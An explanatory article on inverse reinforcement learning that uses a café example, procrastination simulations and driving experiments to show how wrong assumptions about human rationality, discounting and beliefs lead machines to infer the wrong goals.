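# Misspecified models of people: what happens when a machine's assumptions about human goals and rationality are wrong

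## What a human model is and what it means for it to be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm observes what a person does and infers what the person wants. It suits tasks such as walking or driving, which people perform easily but struggle to spell out as a quantity for a machine to maximise (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The inference always rests on an assumption, called the human model, about how a person's goals produce their behaviour. Every human model is at least slightly wrong about real people, and its errors carry over into the goals that a machine infers and into whatever the machine then does with them.

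A woman leaves her office, walks past one café and enters another further down the street. A machine that will order her coffee tomorrow has to infer which café she prefers. She may have gone to the second because she likes it more, or because she didn't notice the first, thought it was closed, or had a friend waiting in the second. Her walk looks the same in every case, so it is evidence of a preference only if the machine's designers assume something about why she took it.

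### From goals to behaviour

A state is a situation she can be in, such as standing outside the first café. An action is something she can do there, such as going in or walking on. A reward function gives a number to each state or step, according to how much she wants it, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward she can expect from following it. The value of a single action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterward.

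Suppose the first café is worth 1 to her, the second is worth 2 and is one step further on, and γ is 0.9. Outside the first café, going in has a Q of 1 and walking on to the second has a Q of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

A human model is a function from reward functions to policies. It takes what someone wants as input and returns how someone with those wants behaves. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this a "behavioural model" in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and observe that most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

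The oldest assumption is optimal choice, which means the person takes only actions with the highest Q. Ng and Russell built IRL on it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The assumption is brittle because if the woman with rewards of 1 and 2 goes into the first café even once, she has done something the model rules out.

Boltzmann-rational choice leaves room for mistakes:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum is over every action a′ she can take in s.

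The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random. At β = 1 she walks on to her preferred café 69% of the time, and at β = 5, 98% of the time. Ramachandran and Amir used this rule in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) and interpreted β as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well.

The third model is maximum causal entropy. It treats the person as maximising reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random:

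expected sum over time of γᵗ × (reward at step t + α × H), where H is the entropy of her policy at that step.

Entropy measures how evenly she spreads probability over her actions, and α is the weight of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann rule, but with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q in place of the ordinary one. The ordinary Q counts only the best action available at each later step, while the soft Q counts all of them and gives better ones more weight. The Boltzmann-rational person therefore makes mistakes now but values her options as if she would never make another, whereas the maximum-causal-entropy person favours plans that still work out if she makes a mistake. Skalse and Abate give the example of two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. Someone who knows she makes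 mistakes may well take the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this behaviour.

This model grew out of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which made the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The formula works when the result of each action is certain. Gleave and Toyer show that when results depend on chance, the formula implies a person who seeks risk. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) provided the causal version, which conditions each choice only on what the person could have observed by then.

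The two noisy models can make different predictions for the same person with the same goals. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) imagine three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann rule splits probability at each fork, so the route that branches off alone gets one half and the other two get a quarter each.

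In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed a closely related idea, "inverse planning", to explain how people read one another's goals. The observer assumes that the other person plans sensibly and looks for a goal that would explain the plan.

### Running the model backwards

One way to invert a human model is Bayes' rule. The probability of a reward function, given the behaviour, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the behaviour under it:

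P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(behaviour | R).

Suppose the machine considers two possibilities, that the second café is worth 2 to the woman and the first is worth 1, or the reverse. Before the walk, it treats them as equally likely. With β = 1, a woman who prefers the second café walks on with probability 0.69, and one who prefers the first does so with probability 0.25. After one walk, the machine assigns a probability of 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.25), or 73%, to her preferring the second café. With β = 5, that probability is 99.6%. What the machine infers from the same walk depends heavily on how good a chooser it assumes she is.

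Realistic problems have too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk that tends to spend more time on those with high posterior probability. The prior can also encode knowledge about the task, for instance that most states matter little. Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is a special case of this approach. When the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, their algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under one such prior.

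The alternative is maximum likelihood, which looks for the one reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The algorithm guesses the weights, computes the policy that the human model gives for them, and compares the policy's total for each feature with the person's. It raises the weight of any feature for which the person's total is higher, lowers the weight of any for which it is lower, and repeats the comparison with the new weights until the totals match.

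Bayes' rule keeps every reward function that still fits, but using it takes a lot of computation. When Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022, researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, but had applied methods based on maximum causal entropy to simulated robots with continuous movement. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the maximum entropy method in its maximum likelihood form.

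### Error, ignorance and misspecification

Machines can end up unsure or mistaken about a person for several reasons, and only one of them is a wrong human model.

Random error is part of the model. On some mornings the woman turns into the first café although she likes the second better, and β sets how often the model expects this. The randomness can also reflect what the observer doesn't know. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers choose optimally and look random only because an outside observer cannot see everything that matters to them. Maximum entropy IRL is a special case of this approach, so the same formula can describe either a fallible person or a poorly informed observer.

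Too little data is a matter of patience. One walk gives 73% for the second café, and three give 95%.

Lack of identifiability is harder to fix, because it remains even with unlimited data and a correct human model. Watching the woman for ever would reveal how often she walks on and, if β is known, the gap of 0.8 between her two Q-values. Rewards of 1 and 2 produce that gap, but so do rewards of 10 and 12, and the machine cannot distinguish them however many times it sees her walk past these two cafés. Often this does not matter. Skalse and Abate show that for the three standard models the ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine uses the learned reward function in the environment where it learned it. In a different environment, it can matter. If the woman could also go straight home, worth 5, she would do best to leave if her rewards were 1 and 2, but to stay for coffee if they were 10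 and 12.

Misspecification is different again: the person's actual rule differs from the human model, so that no setting of the model describes her correctly. Skalse and Abate put this compactly. Let R* be the true reward function, g the person's actual rule and f the human model. With unlimited data the machine settles on some reward function R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R\*).

In words, R′ reproduces what she does. If f and g are the same function, R′ is at worst a reward that her behaviour cannot distinguish from the true one. If they differ, R′ may be something she does not want at all. Suppose she would much prefer the first café, but it opened last week and she has not noticed it. She walks past it ten mornings in a row. With β = 1, the machine now puts the odds at about 26,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong café. More data would help if the machine were only ignorant of her preference, but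 here each further morning makes it more certain of the wrong answer.

Skalse and Abate regard some misspecification as unavoidable outside very narrow settings, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They also cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of a human model are wrong, and what consequences each error has, than to ask whether the model is wrong.

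### The parts that can be wrong

| Part of the model | Usual assumption | How the woman could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | She picks the best action, or misses it at random | She goes to the second café from habit and compares nothing |
| Discounting | Every step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor | She sets out for the second café and gives in at the door of the first |
| Beliefs | She knows what is there and what her actions lead to | She thinks the first café is closed |
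| Choice set | Her options are those on the machine's list | The first café takes only cash and she has none |
| Communicative intent | She acts for the result, not to inform an observer | She is showing a new colleague the way to the second café |
| Candidate rewards | Her true reward function is among those the machine considers | She came to see a friend, and the machine considers only coffee and distance |
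| Mental model (what she believes about the machine) | It has no effect on what she does | She expects the machine to have ordered for her at the second café |

Psychologists have long documented some of these departures. Skalse and Abate point to a large body of experiments in which people discount hyperbolically, so that a short delay lowers a reward's value a great deal when the reward is near and very little when it is far off. They cite other experiments in which people respond to risk itself and not only to the average outcome, which is a fault in the choice rule. Both are systematic biases that push behaviour in a regular direction, so they do not average out as random error does.

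A designer can rarely tell from a single observation which part of the model is wrong. A woman will walk past the first café every time if she thinks it is closed, but also if she has no cash. A designer who corrects the wrong row of the table can therefore fit her walks perfectly and still predict wrongly once she visits a cash machine. Errors in some parts also matter more than errors in others. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight error in the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

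### Predicting people and recovering their goals

How much a wrong model matters depends on what the model is for. In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate separate two reasons for doing IRL. One is to imitate a person, such as a skilled driver. The inferred reward function then only has to help the machine drive, even if it doesn't capture the driver's true motives. The other is to serve the person, which requires knowing those motives.

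The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues (2008) is an example of prediction and imitation. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and fitted their path model to a fifth of the usable trips. On the rest, the model's most likely route matched the driver's over 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for a Boltzmann rule and 72.4% for a model that used only travel time. These scores measure agreement between routes, and none compares the weights the model learned for turns and side streets with what the drivers cared about. A model can also imitate a driver well without learning the correct weights. Once the imitator's feature totals match the person's, it earns as much reward as the person, whatever the person's true weights, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Ziebart and colleagues take this guarantee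 from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

A machine can predict a person's choices correctly and still be wrong about her preferences, or the reverse. If the woman in the café example has not noticed the new café, the machine predicts every morning correctly but infers the opposite of her true preference. Suppose instead that she prefers the second café but chooses with β = 1. After observing a single walk to the second café, a machine that assumes optimal choice ranks the cafés correctly but predicts that she will never enter the first, which she actually visits on about 31 mornings in 100.

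Prediction is the more urgent need in human-aware planning, where a machine chooses its actions while taking account of a person who shares its surroundings. The machine needs a model of what the person will do, and often of the person's mental model of the machine, since people adapt to what they expect it to do.

The models described so far are structured models, which include assumed goals, assumed beliefs and a choice rule. A designer who only needs to predict behaviour may not want a reward function, and can instead use a black-box model, which engineers fit to data without any of these assumptions. For example, a neural network could take in the hour, the weather and the woman's past visits and return a probability for each café. Its predictions do not depend on her choosing well or knowing the street. But it contains no reward function, so anyone who wants to learn from it which café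 she would rather be in must again assume something about how her wants produce her walks.

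## How a wrong model turns accurate data into a wrong goal

No one can observe a reward function directly, so a machine can only test its guesses against a person's behaviour and keep the one that best predicts that behaviour. It does this even when its model of the person is wrong. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that, with enough data, it will then settle on the guess whose predictions under the wrong model come closest to the actual behaviour.

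### Where the estimate settles

Take a person who faces the same choice many times and picks one of two options with frequency p. With its reward parameter set to θ, the human model gives that option a probability q(θ). Over many choices, the average log-likelihood approaches

p log q(θ) + (1 − p) log(1 − q(θ)).

Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes this as large as possible. The KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another, is here

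KL(θ) = p log(p / q(θ)) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q(θ))).

The two expressions add up to p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which does not depend on θ, so the θ with the highest likelihood also has the smallest KL divergence. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, worked out the theory for models in general. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, describes the limit as the best approximation to the truth that the assumed model allows.

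White warned that this limit may or may not be correct for the quantity the analyst cares about. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that someone who fits a curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. That mistake concerns only the scatter around the curve, whereas a wrong discount factor is a mistake about the curve itself.

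Bayes' rule leads to the same place. After n choices, the posterior odds of one value θ₁ over another value θ₂ are roughly

prior odds × exp(n × (KL(θ₂) − KL(θ₁))).

If one parameter value has even a slightly lower KL divergence from the true distribution of choices than another, the posterior odds in its favor grow exponentially with the number of choices. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior ends up confined to the values with the lowest divergence. If several values tie, it may never settle on one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) show in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that if a single value is closest, the posterior becomes a bell curve around it and narrows as data accumulate.

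The width of that bell curve can be wrong too. In one of their examples, the analyst estimates an average and assumes the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is really 3, an interval that should contain the best-fitting value 95% of the time contains it only 49% of the time.

### A reward two steps away

Suppose a person chooses between 1 unit now and θ units after two steps. The true θ is 3, her discount factor γ is 0.5 and her rationality parameter β is 4. The delayed option is worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to her now, which is 0.25 less than the immediate one. She therefore picks the delayed option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(4 × 0.25)), or about 27% of the time.

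A machine that has the correct β but assumes γ = 0.9 can reproduce this frequency exactly, with zero KL divergence. It needs 0.9² × θ = 0.75, so it infers θ ≈ 0.93. This makes the delayed item worth slightly less to her than the immediate one, when it is actually worth three times as much. If the machine could give her either item at once, it would choose the one she values less.

More data makes the problem worse by narrowing the machine's estimate around the wrong value of θ. Starting from a flat prior, its 95% interval for θ runs from about 0.79 to 1.06 after 100 choices and from 0.91 to 0.94 after 10,000. Each choice multiplies the odds of 0.93 over the true value of 3 by about 37 on average. The machine's predictions are correct, so checking them doesn't reveal the error.

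We can add an equal number of choices between 1 unit and θ units, both available immediately. She takes the θ units in more than 99.9% of these. With γ = 0.9, no value of θ fits both sets of choices, since the delayed choices imply θ ≈ 0.93 and the immediate ones imply θ = 3. The best fit to all the data is θ ≈ 1.30. It predicts that she takes the delayed option 55% of the time, but she takes it only 27% of the time. It also predicts that she takes the θ units 77% of the time when both options are immediate. The machine now ranks the items correctly, though it puts θ at less than half its true value. More usefully, anyone who compares its predictions with her choices can see that something is wrong.

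The compromise also depends on the mix of data. With nine delayed choices for every immediate one, the best fit is θ ≈ 1.02, and with the proportions reversed it is 1.73. With the correct γ, the best fit would be 3 for every mix. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, makes the same point using a straight line fitted to a curve, whose slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from, even with many data points. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where the estimate reflects noise because there are too few data. A designer can look for misspecification by fitting the model separately to different kinds of situation and checking whether the estimates agree.

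### How a noise parameter absorbs bias

The misfit in this example is visible only because the machine holds β at 4. IRL systems commonly estimate the amount of random error along with the reward. If the machine also estimates β, it can fit both frequencies exactly, with θ ≈ 1.20 and β ≈ 39, but θ is then even further from 3 than it was with β fixed at 4.

| Choice | Person picks θ units | Fitted to delayed choices only (θ = 0.93, β = 4) | Fitted to both (θ = 1.30, β = 4) | Fitted to both, β free (θ = 1.20, β = 39) |
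|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now or θ after two steps | 27% | 27% | 55% | 27% |
| 1 now or θ now | over 99.9% | 43% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 1 now or θ after one step | 88% | 34% | 66% | 96% |

This works because the Boltzmann rule depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. Two adjustable numbers are enough to match two frequencies, whatever the discount factor. The error reappears only with a third kind of choice, in the last row, where the gap between 88% and 96% is much easier to miss than the earlier gaps.

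Here the machine concludes that the person hardly ever makes mistakes. Other biases make people look erratic, which lowers the estimate of β. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider a diner who walks towards a vegetarian café but stops to eat donuts at a shop just before it, even though an identical donut shop was closer to where she started. Her route doesn't fit a consistent preference for either the café or donuts, so a machine that allows only random error has to conclude that she makes many errors.

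Hyperbolic discounting offers another explanation, because donuts become especially tempting when they are only a moment away. In a further example, the diner eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model that omits this bias infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise, which makes its predictions of her future choices very uncertain. The model of Evans and colleagues, which allows for the bias, gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. This support is weak, but it grows if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely. With only three observations, the prior on noise largely determines how much the model attributes to bias.

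Missing information can have the same effect. Steinhardt imagines a model of drink purchases that has no data on the weather, although people prefer cold drinks on warm days. The fitted model can attribute the effect of temperature to a correlated variable, become less certain about what each customer wants, or move the values of the drinks closer together so that random error more easily changes the choice. This last adjustment has the same effect on predicted choices as lowering β, and it makes customers appear to care less about their drinks than they do. A machine can monitor its estimate of β for signs of a poor fit, but a bias can push that estimate in either direction.

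### Nine days of procrastination

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) simulates this process day by day. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of −1, or relax, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth. The machine must infer R from these choices alone.

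A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only reduces the reward. A hyperbolic discounter may keep putting it off. Suppose she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, and the reward R is 5 and arrives three days after she does the work. Working today is worth −1 + 5/4 = 0.25 to her, but working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/5 = 0.5, so she waits. She makes the same calculation every morning until the last. That day her only alternative is not doing the task at all, so she does it for the 0.25.

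Steinhardt and Evans compare two models of Alice. The "Optimal" model assumes that she chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of random error. The "Possibly Discounting" model also allows for the possibility that she discounts hyperbolically, to an unknown degree. In both cases the machine infers R together with the other unknowns.

After six days of waiting, the machine with the Optimal model is very confident that R is smaller than the cost of the work, and so that Alice does not care about the task. When she completes it on the last day, the estimate of R returns to roughly its starting value. Under this model, only an extremely erratic person would behave this way, and such a person's choices reveal almost nothing about what she wants. An assistant using this model would therefore be confidently wrong while a reminder could still help Alice. With the Possibly Discounting model,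 the machine never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Steinhardt and Evans expect the gap between the models to grow with a longer deadline.

The simulation shows what can go wrong when the model leaves out a bias, but adding the bias can also cause errors. People also delay because how hard a task is varies, and tomorrow may be easier. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, analyse an agent with no bias towards the present who has five periods to complete a task. The payoff varies at random between periods. They then fit models that have the correct mean and variance for this payoff but the wrong shape of distribution.

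The models include a factor by which the agent discounts everything in the future, where 1 means no bias. The estimates range from 0.56 to 0.82, so every model implies a bias that does not exist. Yet they all fit the data almost as well as the true model. The worst has an average log-likelihood of −1.596, compared with −1.592 for the truth. Chebolu and Dayan's taxonomy of procrastination adds another possible reason for delay, which is that people may be waiting for a more interesting task. A designer who sees a late finish therefore can't tell from the timing alone which correction to make.

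### Ninety-nine dull days

Long plans also make goals hard to infer. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal, and how the work leads to it, would be correct every time, but even minor errors about the plan could bring its accuracy below 99%. A procedure that selects the most accurate model would then choose the wrong goal.

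Log-likelihood shows roughly how small those errors can be. Suppose the first model assigns boring work a probability of 99% every day. A model with the right goal then fits worse than the first unless it assigns a probability of at least about 94.6% to what she actually does each day. If the plan takes 1,000 days and the first model assigns boring work 99.9%, the threshold rises to 99.2%.

The wrong model eventually makes wrong predictions too. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the model predicts that she will carry on with the boring work, but the data may not include such a day. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet services mostly record short snapshots of many people, which makes it hard to see a plan that takes months. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and making sure that the model gets those right. Here that means day 100, although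 a designer who does not know the goal may not know which day matters.

They also raise an objection to their own argument. Real work involves many small choices, and a model with the right goal should predict them better. For example, a student preparing for an exam chooses different chapters from one reading for pleasure. The model with the right goal would then have an advantage on all 99 days. They consider this objection reasonable, but reply that people have been wrong about such advantages before. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built on trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as little more than a chain of words. The tree structure mattered mainly in uncommon sentences, so getting it right barely improved the average score.

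That reply dates from 2017, and later language models make it harder to interpret. Like the simple chains in the example, these models have no hand-written grammar, which fits the claim that a theoretically motivated structure need not predict best. But they are far more complex than those chains and can handle long, nested sentences. Their success suggests that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, training for prediction can capture rare patterns that simpler models miss. Whether the same holds for human goals is an open question. A student's choice of chapters might reveal the exam to a good enough predictor, but predicting her next chapter well does not by itself separate what she wants from what she does out of habit.

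More varied data would help with the boring work, as it did with the delayed reward, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that it can only help so much. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking may be false even though it accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, including many that never occur. They conclude that standard IRL would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

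One possible fix is to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. This also relies on a model of people, since it assumes that reflection brings their choices closer to what they value.

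## Wrong assumptions about how well people choose

Procrastination like Alice's comes from one bias, the way people discount delayed outcomes. People also overrate their control over chance events, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and plan only a few steps ahead. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared how such biases affect a machine that infers reward functions. They found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can do a great deal of harm, but that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfect chooser if the machine models the bias correctly.

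### Biases as changes to one equation

A person who chooses optimally acts as if she had worked out the value of every state. The usual way to compute those values is to start from a guess, such as zero everywhere, and apply the Bellman update until the numbers stop changing:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, r is the reward for that step, and the sum is over the possible next states. Each round accounts for one more future step. For the woman outside the first café, the better action has a Q of 1.8, so the value of that state is also 1.8.

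Chan and colleagues describe each bias as a change to one part of this equation, with a parameter for its strength. To get noisy choice, they replace the maximum with an average that gives more weight to better actions:

Σ x(a) exp(β x(a)) / Σ exp(β x(a)), where x(a) is the value of action a and both sums run over the actions.

With β = 1, standing outside the first café is worth 1.55 instead of 1.8, because this person, unlike the plain Boltzmann-rational one, takes into account the mistakes she will make later.

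The illusion of control is a change to the transition probabilities. The person plans with

Pₙ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ, where the sum runs over every next state s″.

Suppose a move has two possible outcomes and works 80% of the time. Someone with n = 3 plans as if it worked 98% of the time, and someone with n = 0.1 plans as if it worked 53% of the time.

Loss aversion changes the reward, so that a gain of r counts as log(1 + r) and a loss of r counts as −c log(1 + r). With c = 2, the person refuses an even chance of winning 100 or losing 10, because she would need a possible win of at least 120.

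Other changes produce an optimist, who overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a person who cares about the best moment of an experience instead of the total. A short-sighted person either has a lower γ or stops after h rounds of the update, in which case nothing more than h steps away affects her choice.

For hyperbolic discounting, Chan and colleagues replace r + γV(s′) with

(r + V(s′)) / (1 + k V(s′)).

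A single reward R that is d steps away is then worth V = R / (1 + dkR), which has the right hyperbolic shape. But this formula doesn't produce the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting can cause. Each step of delay adds k to 1/V, whatever the reward, so someone who prefers the larger, later of two rewards when both are far off still prefers it when the smaller one is within reach. Evans and colleagues describe a discounter whose preference does reverse. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but she also prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, so she takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

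### People who foresee temptation and people who don't

To capture this change of mind, Evans and colleagues divide a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, counting d anew each time the person actually makes a choice. They must also specify how she expects to choose later. A naive discounter expects to keep ranking her options as she does today, while a sophisticated discounter foresees that she will rank them again when she reaches the later choice.

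Some made-up numbers for their restaurant example show the difference. Suppose k = 1 and a diner values donuts at 4 and a meal at the vegetarian café at 9. One donut shop is three steps away. The direct route to the café takes six steps and passes an identical donut shop after four. A detour that avoids the second shop takes seven steps.

At the start, a naive diner values the café at 9/7 ≈ 1.29 and the nearer donuts at 4/4 = 1, so she sets out for the café by the direct route. At the door of the second shop, she values donuts at 4 and the café, two steps further on, at 9/3 = 3, so she goes in. A sophisticated diner with the same tastes knows that the direct route would end in donuts, which makes it worth only 4/5 = 0.8. The detour is worth 9/8 ≈ 1.13, so she takes it and reaches the café. Without the detour, she would go to the nearer donut shop.

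An observer who understands the naive diner can infer from her walk that the café is worth more than 7 to her, because she passed the nearer donuts, and less than 12, because she gave in at the second shop. If she did not discount at all, she would walk straight to the café whether it was worth 5 or 500, and the observer would learn only that she prefers it to donuts.

The observer can rank the places correctly without having k exactly right. With k = 0.5, the same walk implies that the café is worth between 6.4 and 8. The true value of 9 is outside this range, but the observer still ranks the café above donuts.

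Evans and colleagues' algorithm has to infer k. It considers a grid of possible rewards, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, along with whether the diner is naive, sophisticated or does not discount, and computes a probability for every combination. Several explanations usually fit a single walk. The detour, for instance, also fits a diner who wanted noodles and did not know that the noodle shop further along was closed.

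### Biased behaviour can reveal more than optimal behaviour

Chan and colleagues tested how general this effect is. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, in which every action leads to one of two next states. Three of the states carry rewards, and each reward can take one of four values, so there are 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a bias acts for 3, 15 or 30 steps. A machine whose model of the person includes the correct type and strength of bias then computes the exact Bayesian posterior over the candidate reward functions.

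The machine's score was its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function, so a lower score is better. With no data, the machine gives each of the 64 candidates a probability of 1/64, and its log loss is 4.16. If it gave the true reward function a probability of 50%, its log loss would be 0.69.

For every bias except loss aversion, the machine learned more from the biased person than from an optimal one at one or more strengths of the bias, given enough data. The advantage grew with the number of steps. Loss aversion may be the exception because a loss-averse person in this model still plans perfectly, but for distorted rewards, so her behaviour need not vary more with those rewards than an optimal person's does.

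At 30 steps the most informative person was a strong optimist, followed by a person with n = 0.1 and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The person with n = 0.1 has the reverse of an illusion of control, because they treat the possible outcomes of each action as almost equally likely even when one is much more probable. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias before comparing it with optimal choice, which favours the biases. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The experiment is good evidence that a bias can help, but it does not show whether ordinary people's biases have a helpful strength.

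They found much the same in a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two reward cells. Each reward could be worth a whole number from 0 to 4, and falling into a hole subtracted 10. Suppose one reward is worth 4. From some starting points, the optimal person detours around a hole to reach that reward whether the other is worth 1 or 0. Someone who looks only five steps ahead walks toward the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so her path reveals more about its value than the optimal path does.

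The driving task works the same way. A simulated driver wants to merge into the right lane, which has two slower cars, and keep up her speed. The four candidate reward functions differ only in the weight they give to speed. Her planning horizon is 3, 5 or 7 steps, and the machine assumes the correct one. She takes the first step of her plan and then plans again. With a horizon of 7, she merges between the two cars whatever the weight. With a horizon of 3 or 5, she also merges if the weight is low, but if it is high enough she drives off the road to pass the front car.

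| Measure | Horizon of 3 | Horizon of 5 | Horizon of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Normalised return | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

The first two measures come from approximate Bayesian inference over the four candidates. The prior has a log loss of 1.386, so the machine learns almost nothing with a horizon of 7. The other two measures come from a maximum likelihood method. Cosine similarity is 1 when the inferred weights are in the correct proportions. Normalised return measures how well a car does when it follows the inferred weights, on a scale where the best drive scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0.

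These gains seem to depend on a single manoeuvre. If one of the four weights led to overtaking and the other three to merging, perfect inference would give an average log loss of 0.824, which matches the figure for a horizon of 5. An even split would give 0.693, very close to the figure for 3. Chan and colleagues also helped the maximum likelihood results by starting the search at the true weights, to stop it getting stuck elsewhere. The best driving came from a horizon of 5, although the weights inferred there were not the closest to the truth.

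Chan and colleagues explain the pattern with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another. Let θ be the person's reward function and π her policy. Then

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π),

where H(θ) is the uncertainty about θ before seeing any behaviour and H(θ | π) is the uncertainty that remains once the whole policy is known. No method of inference can improve on the prior by more than this, on average. If every candidate reward function leads to the same drive, the mutual information is zero and watching the drive is useless.

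They prove that noisy choices can reveal more than optimal choices about what a person values, and that this gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between an action worth θ, where θ is a positive whole number, and an action worth nothing. An optimal person always takes the first action, so an observer learns nothing about θ from her policy. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Every θ gives a different percentage, so an observer who knows her policy can work out θ exactly.

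In practice, a machine has to estimate the percentage from a limited number of choices. If θ is 10, the person takes the worthless action only about once in 22,000 choices, so it would take a very large number of choices to tell a θ of 10 from a θ of 11. The proof sets an upper limit on what the machine could learn, and a machine that sees only short demonstrations may learn much less.

Uncertainty, like bias, can make behaviour depend more closely on what a person wants. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that this can happen even when the person chooses optimally. The paper deals with choices between two options where the person can make two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient can miss an illness or treat needlessly. If she is certain of the diagnosis, she treats the sick and sends the healthy home, however bad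 she thinks each mistake would be. If she is unsure, the probability of illness at which she starts to treat reveals how she weighs the two mistakes.

### Treating bias as noise can be worse than ignoring the person

So far we have compared biased people with optimal ones, and the machine has had a correct model of each. To see the effect of a wrong model, we have to keep the biased behaviour the same and change only the machine's assumption about it. Chan and colleagues did this by making the machine assume Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 10, whatever the person's actual bias.

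In both the random problems and the driving task, using a wrong model of the person did far more damage than any difference between the biases. The machine's inferences could even end up worse than its prior, so it would have done better not to watch the person at all. With a correct model, watching cannot make the inferences worse on average, because mutual information is never negative. But a machine with a wrong model can become confident in the wrong reward function. If it ends up giving the true one a probability of 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9, compared with 4.16 under the prior.

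The grid of ice shows how this happens. A person who can look only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the other one is more than four steps away. A machine that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice wrongly treats her as having compared the two, and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one.

So irrationality can help a machine infer a person's goals, but only if the machine models her bias correctly. A bias can make her behaviour vary more with her goals, which gives the machine more evidence about them. A machine that assumes the wrong rule draws the wrong conclusion from the same behaviour.

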